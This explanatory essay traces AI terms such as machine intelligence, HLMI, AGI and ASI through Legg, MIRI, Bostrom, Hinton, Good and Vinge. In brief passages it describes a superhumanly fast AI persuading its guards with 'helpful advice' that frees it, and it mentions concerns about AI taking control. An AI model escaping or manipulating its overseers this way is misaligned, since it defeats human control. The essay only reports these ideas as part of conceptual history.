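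Legg and Hutter grant that the simplest hypothesis is sometimes wrong. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, asks "Yes or No?" about each, and hands over the money after every "Yes". By the thirteenth note, "Yes" is clearly the intelligent answer, even if the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who gives it. Someone who missed the pattern might say "No" and survive by luck. The example shows why they reward good reasoning on average rather than in every case, but it doesn't justify the exact weight they give to simple environments.

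Nothing in the formula is specific to machines, and Legg and Hutter say the agent could be "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the definition "non-anthropocentric", meaning it doesn't take people as the standard. The word "machine" in Legg and Hutter's title reflects the problem they started from, which was how to compare systems with senses and bodies quite unlike ours.

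### *Machine Super Intelligence* and MIRI

Legg called his 2008 doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*. It won a $10,000 Singularity prize, according to the reference list in Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). The title adds "super" to "machine intelligence", which doesn't specify a level of intelligence. Legg probably just extended the wording of the 2007 paper, which describes AIXI, the idealised agent at the top of the scale, under the heading "A super intelligent agent". Hutter called the underlying theory "universal artificial intelligence". The two worked on the same mathematics and wrote papers together, so their different terms evidently didn't reflect a disagreement.

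The best-known organisation to adopt "machine intelligence" is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit concerned with the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. In December 2012 it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and agreed to drop "Singularity" from its name so that the two organisations would not be confused. It chose the new name after "much discussion and market research" (MIRI, 2013).

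The institute said it wanted a very general name. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and had warned that an organisation's activities can change. The institute also liked "MIRI" because it was easy to spell and pronounce, and thought the name suited its turn towards technical research. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) contrasts this research with the institute's earlier "movement-building".

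These are reasons to drop "Singularity", but most of them don't favour "machine" over "artificial". The institute gave the Stanford AI Laboratory as one example of a suitably general name. The point about pronunciation might be the only exception, since "Artificial Intelligence Research Institute" would have been shortened to AIRI. In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one reader found "machine intelligence" less worn and thought it suggested general intelligence more than narrow AI, but didn't know whether those were the actual reasons.

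MIRI's general name also left out the level of intelligence the institute cared about most. It still described its mission as ensuring that "smarter-than-human intelligence" benefits society, but the name would have fit an institute that studied chess programs equally well. Altman had to specify the level too in his blog posts two years later, so he wrote about "superhuman machine intelligence".

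### High-level machine intelligence in the surveys

Researchers who survey experts about the future of AI have to specify a level of machine intelligence, because nobody can estimate when a machine of unspecified ability will be built. Michie had already faced this problem in 1972. Powell describes how Michie asked the participants at Lake Como when there would be machines with "intelligence approximating that of adult humans", and later gave the survey to 67 British and American computer scientists.

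The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They defined it as machine intelligence that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They said they wanted to avoid existing terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which might associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. MIRI's researchers had similarly worried about "partisan" names.

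Taken literally, the definition sets a low bar for some jobs, since a typical human can't perform surgery at all. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of each profession. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote "human-level machine intelligence" instead, which has the same initials. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes his suggestion that human-level machine intelligence might lead to superintelligence fairly soon.

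AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed thousands of machine-learning researchers since 2016, kept the name HLMI but raised the standard. In its surveys, HLMI is achieved when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to disregard any advantage that comes from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

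A system that did most jobs as well as an ordinary professional, but cost more than the professional's salary, would count as HLMI under Müller and Bostrom's definition but not under AI Impacts'. The same is true of a system that could do every job except a few difficult ones. Respondents can tell from "high-level" that there is a threshold, but they have to read the definition to find out where it is.

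### Why it stayed a minority term

The surveys show that the main drawback of "machine intelligence" for people concerned with advanced AI is that it needs a qualifier to refer to the systems they want to discuss. Michie, Legg, Bostrom, MIRI and Altman all added one without much trouble, but each ended up with a different phrase. People who started from "AI" could use the matching abbreviations "AGI" and "ASI".

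"AI" was also well established before any of them began. Lighthill used it in his title even though he was reviewing work from a department of machine intelligence, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* uses it to describe what the journal covers. This explanation of why "machine intelligence" stayed rare is inferred from usage, and it does not depend on "artificial" being the better word.

The essay *What is artificial about AI* suggests a return to "machine intelligence". It argues that treating AI as separate from people and superior to them hides that people make it and keep remaking it, and makes attempts to regulate it seem futile. But it grants that "artificial intelligence" is too well established, in science and among the public, for another name to replace it entirely.

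## How machine, artificial and biological intelligence differ

Michie's circle could treat "machine intelligence" and "AI" as synonyms because everything they built was both a machine and artificial. The terms stop being interchangeable when people discuss minds copied from brains or grown from living cells, which also call for a third word, "biological". The three words describe different properties, not ranges on a single scale. "Artificial" describes a thing's origin, "biological" its substrate, and "machine" how it is built and works, roughly as an arrangement of parts that does a job.

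A machine can be made of any suitable material. A clock is a machine whether its gears are brass or wood, but a lump of brass is not. Treating "machine" as a word for the substrate too causes no problems when discussing computers, but the same thing could be artificial, biological and a machine at once. A yeast cell that engineers have altered to produce insulin is arguably all three.

### Bostrom's five routes

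Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines superintelligence only by its level of intelligence. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, quote his remark that the definition is "noncommittal about how the superintelligence is implemented". The book then describes five ways to reach superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations.

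Bostrom described several kinds of AI research in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Programmers could work from mathematical first principles, copy some of the brain's methods, or rely on brute computing power. He preferred the mathematical approach because it would force programmers to understand what they were building. Today's language models are closer to the other two, since developers train very large neural networks without fully understanding the result.

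Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into software. Technicians would freeze the brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph the slices through microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons, add a model of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer. Nick Bostrom thought this needed advanced technology but no new theoretical breakthrough. The copy could run faster than the original. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, he imagines an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed and writing a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Five hours at that speed would equal almost six years of human thinking.

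Biological enhancement includes better nutrition, which gives modest gains, and genetic methods. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation could choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman estimated that choosing the best of two embryos would gain about 4 IQ points over the average, and the best of a thousand about 24. Each additional embryo adds less because very high predictions are rare. Several rounds of selection within one human generation, using eggs and sperm derived from stem cells, would avoid these diminishing gains. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's book, genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

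Brain-computer interfaces connect a brain directly to a computer. Erler and Müller explain that some read brain activity from outside the skull and others use implanted electrodes. They already let some paralysed people control tablets and robotic limbs. Bostrom doubted that they would produce superintelligence. Implant surgery is risky, and implants would struggle to deliver information as fast as the eyes already do. He also thought that the brain has other bottlenecks, such as making sense of the data. One brain also couldn't simply download from another, because each represents concepts in its own way.

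Networks and organisations become more capable through faster communication, better incentives and less bureaucracy. Bostrom calls the end result *collective superintelligence*, which he defines as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

Bostrom did not consider the five paths to superintelligence equally promising. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* shows biological enhancement alone leading to at most a weak form of superintelligence. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that however far people enhanced the cortex, machines could ultimately process far more information. He still wanted more capable humans first, so that they could supervise the transition to machine superintelligence. He expected them to speed it up, since they would also be better at computer science.

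### What the adjective in ASI excludes

A superintelligence therefore does not have to be artificial. The word "artificial" most clearly excludes a superintelligence that nobody made, such as a superintelligent species that evolved on another planet. Among Bostrom's routes, it probably also excludes genetically enhanced people, and perhaps networks of people. Brain emulations are harder to classify. Bostrom lists emulation and AI as separate routes, whereas Eth (2017) counts emulation as one of three main paths to AGI, which makes it a kind of AI.

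In practice, "artificial" excludes very few kinds of superintelligence that anybody expects soon. *SRG 4* concludes that most of the routes to superintelligence probably lead to machine superintelligence in the end. One reader there tested whether this had to be so by replacing the machine in the classic argument for an intelligence explosion with an "ultraintelligent person". If such a person could improve people, each generation would produce a cleverer one. Another reader objected that even someone far cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann could not be an expert in every field, because a person has too little time and memory. Each round would also take a couple of decades, since the improved people have to grow up. The argument does not strictly need a machine, but improvement would be much faster with one, which helps explain why writers can drop "artificial" and still expect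 readers to think of AI.

### Living neurons on a chip

Some researchers already build computing devices from living neurons. The Australian company Cortical Labs is the best known. In 2022 its researchers and academic colleagues described DishBrain, a layer of about 800,000 human and mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes, connected to the video game *Pong*. Electrical pulses signalled where the ball was, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. After a hit the neurons received a predictable pulse, and after a miss they received a burst of noise. The team expected the neurons to adjust in ways that made their input more predictable, and reported longer rallies within five minutes of play. The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience", and other scientists published an objection to the word "sentience".

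In March 2025 Cortical Labs launched a commercial version, the CL1, for about $35,000. The company grows the CL1's neurons from human stem cells, and a built-in life-support system keeps them alive for up to six months. In early 2026 the company showed neurons on a CL1 playing the video game *Doom*, though not well.

In 2023, Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and colleagues proposed a related programme, "organoid intelligence", to compute with brain organoids, which are tiny three-dimensional clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Later that year, a team at Indiana University trained a system containing an organoid to tell eight speakers apart by their vowels. It was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. But ordinary software interpreted the organoid's responses, and the team adjusted only that software during training, so it is hard to say how much the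 tissue contributed to the result. No system built from living neurons comes close to the abilities of a current language model.

### Five cases

These devices do not fit the usual vocabulary. Neither do emulations, enhanced people or organisations.

| Case | Origin | Substrate | Artificial? | Biological? | Machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current language model | designed and trained by people | silicon chips | yes | no | yes |
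| Brain emulation | evolved, then copied by people | silicon chips | yes, but its design is not | no, but its structure comes from a brain | yes |
| Neurons on a chip | evolved cells, grown and wired up by people | living neurons and electrodes | partly | yes, apart from the chip | unclear |
| Genetically enhanced human | born, with genes that people chose or edited | a living brain | unclear | yes | not in ordinary speech |
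| Large organisation | founded by people, then grown | people, files and computers | unclear | partly | only as a metaphor |

It is unclear whether "artificial" applies when people make only part of a thing. Engineers grow the neurons for a CL1 and decide what signals they get, but nobody designed how a neuron works. Enhancement is also a matter of degree. Parents who choose one of ten embryos get one that could have arisen naturally. If scientists wrote an entire genome from scratch, it would be much harder to deny that the result was artificial. There is no obvious point between these two cases where the word starts to apply.

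Organisations are harder to classify. One commenter on *SRG 4* argues that a social or economic system literally is an artificial intelligence, because it senses its environment and chooses actions that further its goals. If "artificial" only means "made by people", this is hard to refute for a company, which has founders and a charter. It is less convincing for a market or a religion, which may have grown without anyone designing it. And even in a company, people do most of the thinking, and nobody designed them.

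Superintelligence is a level of capability, and the economist Glen Weyl thinks some organisations have already reached it. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement of his talk, *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For*, describes religions, corporations, markets and democracies as the "real superintelligences" that already surround us. Bostrom's definition rules them out, because it requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform every existing system, and no existing system can outperform itself. Genewein and colleagues also treat large groups of experts as the baseline that an ASI has to beat.

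"Biological" can refer to living material or to the design that evolved in it. Some writers call a brain emulation a biological superintelligence because it has a brain's architecture, even though it runs on silicon. Mixed systems are also hard to classify. A company that hands more and more of its thinking to AI becomes less biological while remaining the same company. A reader of *SRG 4* made a similar point about teams of humans and AI, where most of the superintelligence would come from the AI.

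### Hinton's "digital intelligence"

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, instead sorts intelligence by whether the software can be separated from the hardware. Engineers make digital chips so precisely that the same model runs on any of them, though this takes a lot of energy. If one chip breaks, the model can run on another, so Hinton calls it immortal.

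A brain is mortal in Hinton's sense. Its knowledge consists of connections suited to its own neurons, and those connections would be useless in another brain. When the brain dies, its knowledge is lost, except for what the person has taught others. Hinton describes education as "a slow and painful process" in which the learner tries to mimic the teacher's outputs.

Copies of a digital model can share what they learn much more directly than people can. The strength of each connection in a neural network is a number, called a weight, and the network learns by changing its weights. Suppose a particular weight is 0.500 in two identical copies. Training on legal texts would raise it by 0.040 in one copy, and training on chemistry texts would lower it by 0.010 in the other. The average change is +0.015, so both copies set the weight to 0.515. If they do the same for every other weight, the copies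 remain identical, and each has learned from texts that only the other was trained on. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

Geoffrey Hinton said in a 2026 podcast, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, that copies of an AI model with a trillion connections share on the order of a trillion bits in each exchange. *Hinton*, a set of online notes on one of his lectures, gives his estimate for human speech as about 100 bits a sentence. By these estimates, one exchange carries as much information as ten billion sentences, which would take a person about 1,600 years to say at one sentence every five seconds.

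That comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because the size of a message does not measure how much the receiver learns from it. Engineers can often compress such updates by a factor of several hundred with little loss. But even if only one bit in a thousand is useful, the equivalent of ten million sentences remains, so the conclusion is largely unchanged.

In an interview that Digital Scholarship excerpts, Hinton also said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more. He inferred that they had a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections. But a large language model trains on trillions of words, many thousands of times more than a person hears or reads while growing up. Since the chatbot stores more facts per connection but the person learns far more from each sentence, which is the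 better learner depends on whether connections or data are scarce.

Hinton has compared digital copies of an AI to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. In OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (roughly, "Do copies of an AI really learn and share instantly?"), a physicist objects, among other things, that chatbots in public use do not learn like this. The physicist says their weights stay fixed between versions, and they seem to learn from a conversation only because the system stores the text and refers back to it. This is a good objection, because Hinton's comparison describes how developers train a model, not what happens when millions of people talk to it.

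The physicist also makes two weaker points, that copies on different hardware compute slightly different results because of rounding, and that one copy's training may raise a weight that another's would lower. Developers routinely train models on thousands of chips at once and settle such conflicts by averaging the changes. This works because the copies synchronise often. If they learned separately for months, their average might well be worse than any one of them.

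*Mortal Computation* (2023) challenges the ranking. It argues that AGI may require computation that is inseparable from its hardware, as in living things, and that such computation has advantages in a world worried about climate change. Hinton agrees about the energy savings, and suggests that very low-power analog chips could learn to exploit the quirks of their own hardware. Such a chip would be an artificial machine, but what it learned would be lost when it stopped working, just as a brain's knowledge is lost at death. Anything the neurons on a CL1 learned would be lost in the same way. The advantage Hinton describes therefore belongs to digital systems, not to all artificial ones.

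His argument sometimes conflates these properties. He writes that digital intelligences should be less susceptible to religion and wars because they are immortal and did not evolve. Immortality follows from being digital, but a digital intelligence can still have an evolved design. A brain emulation, for example, would be just as easy to copy as other digital intelligences, and it might keep whatever makes people fight.

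### "Digital superintelligence"

Elon Musk has used "digital" in this way for more than a decade. In August 2014 he tweeted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." A boot loader is the program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. The joke depends on the contrast between "biological" and "digital", which "artificial" would have spoiled. Erler and Müller describe Musk's ambition to develop brain-computer interfaces that would let people keep up with AI by merging with it. A person who did so would be partly biological and partly digital, which would blur the distinction.

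Hinton used almost the same phrase, "digital super-intelligence", in 2023, when he called for research on how to ensure that such systems never want to take control. The physicist in OhmyNews suspects that he chose "digital" to avoid a quarrel over whether the machine really understands or is conscious. "Artificial intelligence" invites that quarrel because it suggests an imitation of human intelligence, while "digital intelligence" doesn't imply any resemblance to people. If so, Hinton has since joined the quarrel himself. According to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he said in 2026 that AI systems are already conscious and that people will have to accept that "intelligence isn't just biological". Most of his field disagrees with him about consciousness.

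The term "digital" names the property that makes a system easy to copy. It also avoids the suggestion of fakery that bothered Samuel and Altman about "artificial". But it is narrower than "artificial" because it excludes analog chips and living neurons, and an artificial superintelligence could in principle run on either.

### Are organisms machines?

Opposing "machine" to "biological" assumes that living things are not machines. The roboticist Josh Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin dispute this in a 2021 paper, "Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines". They accept that an organism is very unlike a clock or a car, but they think the usual list of differences describes old machines. They argue that predictability no longer separates machines from organisms, because engineers often can't predict what a neural network will do. Evolution doesn't separate them either, because engineers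 now use simulated evolution to design robots. Since the differences keep disappearing, they conclude that biologists and engineers should revise words such as "machine", "robot" and "evolved".

The best example is their own work on xenobots, clumps of frog cells less than a millimetre across, which they and their colleagues described in 2020. An evolutionary algorithm tested many body shapes in simulation and kept the ones that moved best. The researchers then built some of these by hand from skin and heart muscle cells, and several crawled across a dish much as the simulation had predicted. A xenobot is biological in substrate and artificial in origin. It is also a machine by the rough definition given earlier, because it has parts in a planned arrangement that does a job.

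The philosopher Daniel Nicholson had already defended the opposite view in his 2013 paper "Organisms ≠ Machines". His main distinction is that a machine serves the ends of whoever made or uses it, whereas an organism acts on its own behalf, and its parts continually produce and repair one another. This works as a reply to Bongard and Levin because it does not depend on machines being simple or predictable. An unpredictable neural network is still its developer's tool, and switching it off for a month does not damage it. *Mortal Computation* makes the related claim that intelligent behaviour is closely tied to a system's persistence in an environment that could destroy it.

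Nicholson's distinction is real, and he seems right that a frog and a laptop differ in an important way. But the distinction does not match the ordinary use of "biological" and "machine". Xenobots heal when cut, so they maintain themselves as organisms do, though they exist only because researchers wanted them. A robot that repaired itself and found its own power would be partly an organism by Nicholson's test, even if it were made of metal. Bongard and Levin therefore seem right that the two words are not opposites.

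*Cognition spaces* (2026) suggests a way to keep both points. It maps natural, artificial and hybrid systems in a shared space instead of sorting them into fixed categories. Known systems form clusters, and the paper attributes the large gaps between them to accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of design. "Machine" and "biological" have worked well as opposites because computers and animals lie in distant clusters. Xenobots and neurons on chips are among the first systems to fall between those clusters.

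## How "artificial superintelligence" was put together

The word "superintelligence" is more than a century older than the electronic computer. For most of its history it described God, spirits or very clever people. Writers on AI adopted it in the late twentieth century and added "artificial" later.

### Divine superintelligence

*Superintelligence* (Nerlich, 2024), a blog post by a linguist at the University of Nottingham, traces the word through the Oxford English Dictionary and a database of news articles. In the dictionary's earliest example, from 1822, the writer explains that people apply the word "providence" to "the Divine Superintelligence". By 1839 "superintelligence" could also mean the ability to grasp things beyond ordinary human understanding, for example through spiritual insight. The plainer sense of unusually great intelligence dates from about 1876. In an example from 1916,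 the writer mocks the Germans for believing in their own "super-intelligence", and one from 2007 is about film nerds whose superintelligence makes up for their social limitations.

The earliest news article Nerlich found is a 1977 review of *Michaelmas*, a novel by Algis Budrys. Its hero secretly controls world events with help from a self-aware AI that began as a telephone device. In 1981 another article announced a "coming debate" on creating superintelligence and predicted that in decades or centuries people would have to decide whether to build "extremely intelligent machines". Earlier articles may exist, since news databases are patchy for older newspapers, but journalists were using the word for machines by then.

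Nerlich thinks the word is now returning to its religious origins. Her best example is a description of ASI as an "inexhaustible, hyper-intelligent super-being", which a newspaper quoted in 2024, apparently from an IBM blog.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The best-known early definition of a machine far beyond human ability calls it "ultraintelligent" rather than "superintelligent". It comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing and Michie at Bletchley Park. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

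Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time. That is still a high standard, because the person can be different for each activity. The machine has to be far better than the best mathematician at mathematics and the best composer at writing music. It doesn't have to outperform all the world's mathematicians working together.

Good then pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

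The argument has a gap, because people rarely design complicated machines alone. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) reports that producing a new computer chip in the late 1990s took about 400 engineers. Suppose a machine did the work of fifty of the best engineers. It would far surpass any one of them, as Good's definition requires, but not the team of 400. Eight copies of the machine would match the team, and more would surpass it. So the argument can work only if people can afford to run enough copies, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

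Good's argument also explains why he wanted the noun "machine", since the explosion happens because the designer and what it designs are both machines. He could have written "artificial" instead, as the same paper discusses what "the construction of an artificial intelligence" would require. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and wrote that man would probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image".

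### Vinge's superhuman intelligence

The word "machine" was too narrow for what Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had in mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create "superhuman intelligence" within thirty years. He quoted Good's definition but listed four ways to create such intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. People might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

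Only the first of these is an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense, so Vinge wrote about "entities" and "intelligence" instead. He expected that improving people with computers would be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. But he noticed that people who talk about creating superhumanly intelligent beings usually imagine an AI project, and most still do three decades later.

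Vinge's comparison is also less exact than Good's. He never specified which humans a superhuman intelligence has to exceed, or by how much. In 1993 he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good computer could already get the top score on any written intelligence test. He can't have meant test scores as the standard, because that pair would already have been superhuman.

He was more careful about the ways a mind could exceed a human one. He used "weak superhumanity" to mean a mind like ours that runs much faster. He imagined one that thinks a million times faster than its guards. Given years of its own time, he argued, it would surely think of some "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Three years of thought at that speed would take about a minute and a half for the guards.

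"Strong superhumanity" requires a better mind, not just a faster one. Vinge found it hard to describe, but he illustrated it by asking whether a dog's mind run at high speed would reach a human insight in a thousand years of dog time. He thought that most speculation about "superintelligence", a word he used in passing, wrongly assumed the weak kind.

Vinge also imagined a world of "benevolent gods" who could grant people's wishes, and admitted that he might want to become one. His gods and Good's *deus ex machina* give Nerlich some support, and this religious language is older than the current publicity about AI. But neither man seems to have taken his terminology from theology.

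### Bostrom's "best human brains"

Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" a technical term. In a draft dated 10 December 1997, he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from social skills to science (Bostrom 1997). Like Good, he measured a superintelligence against the best individuals. But he replaced "machine" with "intellect" and said the definition left open how anyone would build it. It could be a digital computer, several connected computers, "cultured cortical tissue or what have you".

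The 1998 revision of the paper adds that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, even though they can do things that no individual can. Bostrom's reasons were that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The second reason is stronger, because people can disagree about whether a company is an intellect, but anyone can see that it is slow to reply. Better technology could remove that reason, though. In his 2014 book, Bostrom allowed for collective superintelligence but required it to vastly outperform any existing system.

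He may have had another reason for leaving out "machine". In *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) explained superintelligence to readers interested in transhumanism, a movement that wants people to use technology to exceed their natural limits. He wrote that transhumanists "tend to want to grow into and become superintelligences themselves", through drugs, computer tools, brain implants or uploading their minds. A definition limited to machines would have excluded some of what they hoped to become. This is an inference, since Bostrom did not give it as a reason. His entry also adopts Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superintelligence, including Vinge's example of the dog.

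In the 2014 book, Bostrom compared a superintelligence with "humans" instead of "the best human brains". The new wording is vaguer because it leaves open which humans. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) paraphrase it as superiority to "humanity", which suggests everyone together. They also write that Bostrom replaced Good's "ultraintelligence" with "superintelligence" in the book, but he was already using "superintelligence" in 1997.

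The older definition is still popular. Nerlich discusses it in connection with the 2014 book and found it without attribution in a 2024 newspaper article. She also found that news coverage of "superintelligence" first picked up around the time the book came out and rose almost vertically from around 2022. She attributes the later rise to the release of ChatGPT.

Newspapers had been slower to drop the noun "machine". The Los Angeles Times' 1999 article *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* discusses "super-intelligent machines", a phrase that specifies what kind of thing is intelligent. Bostrom's definition of "superintelligence" also covers enhanced people and brain tissue, so anyone who wants to exclude them has to add another word.

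### How AGI was coined

People added "artificial" to "superintelligence" partly because of another term from the same years, "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used that term in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on arms races. He was worried about molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines build products, including copies of themselves, and about AI that could fully automate military production. Either would let a country multiply its weapons very quickly, so two roughly equal rivals would each feel pressure to start first.

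Gubrud used the phrase for systems that surpass the human brain as well as those that rival it. He does not seem to have been trying to establish a new term, since he also wrote "advanced artificial intelligence" in the same abstract, apparently for the same thing. Few AI researchers noticed the paper.

The term "AGI" spread because of a book. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but preferred it to the alternatives. He learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later. He and Gubrud worked near each other in Maryland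 but did not meet until 2010.

"Real AI" would have caused trouble because it suggests that other researchers' AI is not real and contradicts itself for anyone who takes "artificial" to mean "fake".

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, already called much the same idea "strong AI". Goertzel had two objections to the term. The opposite of "strong AI" is "weak AI", which he thought needlessly insulting to people who build existing systems. Deep Blue, for example, was a rather strong chess player. Kurzweil avoided the insult by contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI", but "strong" and "narrow" are not opposites.

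Goertzel's other objection was that "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy. John Searle had used it for the view, as Goertzel summarises it, that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. Searle named this view to attack it. A researcher who announced plans to build strong AI could therefore end up in an argument about consciousness without having mentioned it. "General" describes only how many kinds of problem a system can deal with, which researchers can test.

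Goertzel, who did most to spread the term "artificial general intelligence", kept "artificial" because people already knew the name "AI". He also liked the term's connection with the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But he had doubts about all three words. He wrote that "artificial" isn't really appropriate, because the aim is not only to build tools, or "artifices". He found "general" problematic because every real system is better at some kinds of problem than others, and "intelligence" because nobody has a clear idea what it means.

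### The third acronym

"Narrow AI" and "AGI" contrasted more clearly than "narrow" and "strong", but neither term described something far beyond human ability. Bostrom's "superintelligence" could be used for that. Adding "artificial" excluded the biological routes, as "machine" had in Good's phrase, and produced an acronym, ASI, that matched AGI.

The full phrase was in print by 2012, in an academic collection of essays on the singularity whose first part is called "A Singularity of Artificial Superintelligence". Somebody may well have used the phrase earlier, and it is not clear who was first.

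The opening chapter of that part is by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), who both worked at the institute that became MIRI. They argue that people may well create human-level AI before 2100, and that there would then be a good chance of an intelligence explosion leading to "vastly superhuman AI". The acronyms "AGI" and "ASI" later came to stand for this sequence, but the chapter's abstract uses neither.

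Two works from 2015 probably made "ASI" better known. In January, the blogger Tim Urban published a two-part essay on his site Wait But Why that divided AI into artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), AGI and ASI. Later that year, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a book called *Artificial Superintelligence*. Both the phrase and the acronym are older. The phrase appears in the 2012 heading, and James Barrat used the acronym in his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*.

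It is harder to say how much either work contributed, because Nerlich counted uses of "superintelligence" on its own and Bostrom's book came out only months before Urban's essay. Urban also relied on Bostrom, quoting his older definition to explain ASI. In that definition, Bostrom had deliberately left open whether a superintelligence is artificial, so Urban was adding "artificial" to a broader concept. Urban also wrote that ASI ranges from a computer just a little smarter than a human to one trillions of times smarter, although Bostrom's definition requires it to be "much smarter".

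The series combines two scales, although its three matching acronyms make it look like one. The step from narrow to general increases breadth, and the step from general to super raises the level of capability. Goertzel makes the same distinction between the "generality" of a system's intelligence and its "degree". The terms don't require a system to become broad before it becomes highly capable, and Stockfish became highly capable at chess without becoming broad.

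El Louadi and Ben Romdhane extend the series from narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence to ultraintelligence, which must also be able to improve its own architecture. Good thought that the ability to design better machines followed from being ultraintelligent, and didn't make it an extra requirement. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane complain that writers use these terms interchangeably, but they do something similar when they present Bostrom's "superintelligence" as a substitute for Good's "ultraintelligence" and then define the two differently.

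### The 2026 definitions

Genewein and colleagues give the most detailed recent version of the series. They define AGI as AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as AI that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually everything. They place universal AI, the theoretical limit of intelligence, above both.

The standard of comparison has risen a long way since the 1990s. Bostrom's example of a weak superintelligence was a copy of a human brain that ran a thousand times faster than the original, so it would do a thousand years of thinking in one year. Genewein and colleagues allow an ASI at most a year, but compare it with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Even ten thousand experts would have 100,000 years of thinking time, a hundred times as much as the fast brain.

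A hundred copies of the fast brain would supply the missing hours of work. Genewein and colleagues would accept this, since they allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. But more hours are not enough if the brain belonged to someone who could never have solved the problem, as Vinge's dog example suggests. Counting copies as part of one system also addresses the gap in Good's argument, because it then matters much less whether the standard is the best engineer or the whole team.

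They also considered a definition that needs no group of experts. A system would be an ASI if it did no better with help from a large group of people than alone. They decided against this definition, which they call "human obsolescence", partly because it could set the bar much higher. People who work with a powerful AI may keep adding something long after the AI has overtaken them. They also thought readers would misunderstand it, since even an AI that needed no help with its thinking would still need people to decide which results are useful to them.

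Genewein and colleagues leave a large gap between their AGI and their ASI. A system that only matched human experts in nearly every field would be far better than the median person but still fall short of the groups in their definition of ASI. They grant that such a system would arguably also be a form of artificial superintelligence, but they don't give it a name.

Universal AI is AIXI, the idealised agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale. Real systems can only approach it. On a fixed set of benchmarks, a large neural network trained for that kind of task might still do better than AIXI. As the set of tasks becomes broader, AIXI is certain to overtake the network eventually, provided that both have learned from the same data.

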